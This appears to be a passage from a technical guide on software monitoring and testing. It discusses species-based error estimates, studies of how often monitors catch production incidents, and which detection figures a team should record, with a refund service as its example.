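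According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if no input has exposed an error so far, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next one will. This holds only if an erroneous run counts as a new species. If the team defines species by paths, defect C can be present in thousands of requests while the estimate falls towards zero, because a refund with the wrong tax rate follows the same path as a correct one. The method also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as past ones, so a limit based on a fuzzer's inputs doesn't apply to customers' requests. A limit based on last week's code doesn't apply to this week's rewrite either, since the rewrite may have new paths.

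### Studying past incidents

Past incidents show how the checks handled real faults under real conditions. The procedure is simple:

1. Collect every incident from a fixed period, including customer complaints and accounting corrections.
2. Record when each fault first had an effect, when somebody or something noticed it, and who or what that was.
3. If a person noticed first, find out why no monitor did.

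*Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) studied incidents from more than 300 Microsoft services in 2022. Monitors detected 96.7% of the incidents. Customer-reported incidents took about 10.7 times as long to detect as monitor-reported ones, and about 3.75 times as long to resolve.

To find out why monitors had missed incidents or detected them too late, the researchers analysed 579 monitoring improvements that engineers made afterwards. The refund service examples in this table are illustrations.

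| Reason for the miss | Share | Example from the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor for the problem | 40% | No rule covers refunds that are too small |
| Missing or unsuitable data | 18% | Events lack the purchase date |
| Wrong alarm logic | 13% | The error threshold is too high |
| Monitor covered too little | 10% | It checks refunds from the website but not the app |
| Broken monitor | 6% | It reads an event that a developer has renamed |
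| Poor documentation | 6% | The engineer on duty doesn't understand the alert |

The remaining 6% were irrelevant. In the largest group, the necessary data already existed but nobody had set up an alarm. Almost half of the monitors that engineers then added checked for behaviour specific to one service, so a general health check would not have been enough. About 27% of the incidents analysed led to outages, rising to 41% where the alarm logic was wrong. The researchers looked only at cases where engineers had improved the monitoring, so faults that no monitor could detect are probably underrepresented.

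Monitoring does worse on severe incidents. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Satarin, 2023) summarises a study by Ghosh and colleagues of 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. Detection worked in 52% of cases, failed for a known reason in about 36%, and was unclear in the rest. Code bugs caused 70% of the incidents that had no monitor, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that teams should rely on better testing for code changes. That 70% is only about nine incidents, but across the whole study code bugs also took longer to detect than most other causes.

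Monitors work less well when wrong output looks normal. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people were the first to report 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other services. Users often had to report bad answers because the service returned them without an error. The AI services' monitors also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Some of the difference may disappear as the services mature, since almost half were still in development or preview.

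Detection rates are much lower in public records. Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 AI incidents (5%) in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026). In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), no alert had fired in 19 of 36 public incidents. The gap between 5% and 96.7% probably has more to do with how incidents get recorded than with how well the monitors work. A company that catches a problem early seldom has to announce it, so public collections contain mostly failures that outsiders discovered. A company's internal records include many incidents that monitors filed automatically, even minor ones, but may omit errors the monitors missed, such as a refund one dollar short that the customer never reports.

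*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared operators' and users' reports of failures in the same cloud services and found little overlap except among major failures. Whichever reports it uses, a study of incidents leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, so the share of recorded incidents that monitors detected is an upper estimate of the share of all faults they detect.

### Figures to record

A team can compare its checks over time if it records five figures.

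| Figure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Faults caught by each layer alone | Run every layer on the same sample of changes, even after one has rejected a change |
| False alarms per week | Count them separately for each layer, with the hours people spent on them |
| Time to detection | Measure from the fault's first effect to the first alarm or complaint |
| Overhead | Measure added time and memory under real traffic, plus fees for reviewer models |
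| Incidents no check covered | Record the missing rule, data or threshold for each |

The first figure shows whether a layer is worth keeping. A reviewer that catches 100 faults adds nothing if the tests catch the same 100, but one that catches only five faults may justify its cost if the tests miss all five.

Using the overlap to estimate the total number of faults as well gives too low a figure when the layers tend to miss the same faults. If one layer catches *a* faults, another catches *b*, and both catch *m* of the same ones, the total would be about *ab/m* if the layers were independent. On the Django patches, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 wrong ones, Haiku at high effort rejected 27, and 22 were the same. The formula gives about 36 wrong patches, two more than the 34 the models found together. The actual number was 55, so both models missed 21 patches rather than the estimated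 two.

Time to detection should include faults that customers or staff reported. Otherwise, a team could switch off its slowest monitor, leave customers to find the faults it would have caught, and appear to detect problems faster.

The number of uncovered incidents needs a similar safeguard, because it is lowest when nobody looks for them. The shop should report it together with the number of randomly chosen refunds that an accountant has checked. Without an audit, a lack of complaints puts no limit on the error rate, but finding no mistakes in 300 audited refunds limits it to about 1%.
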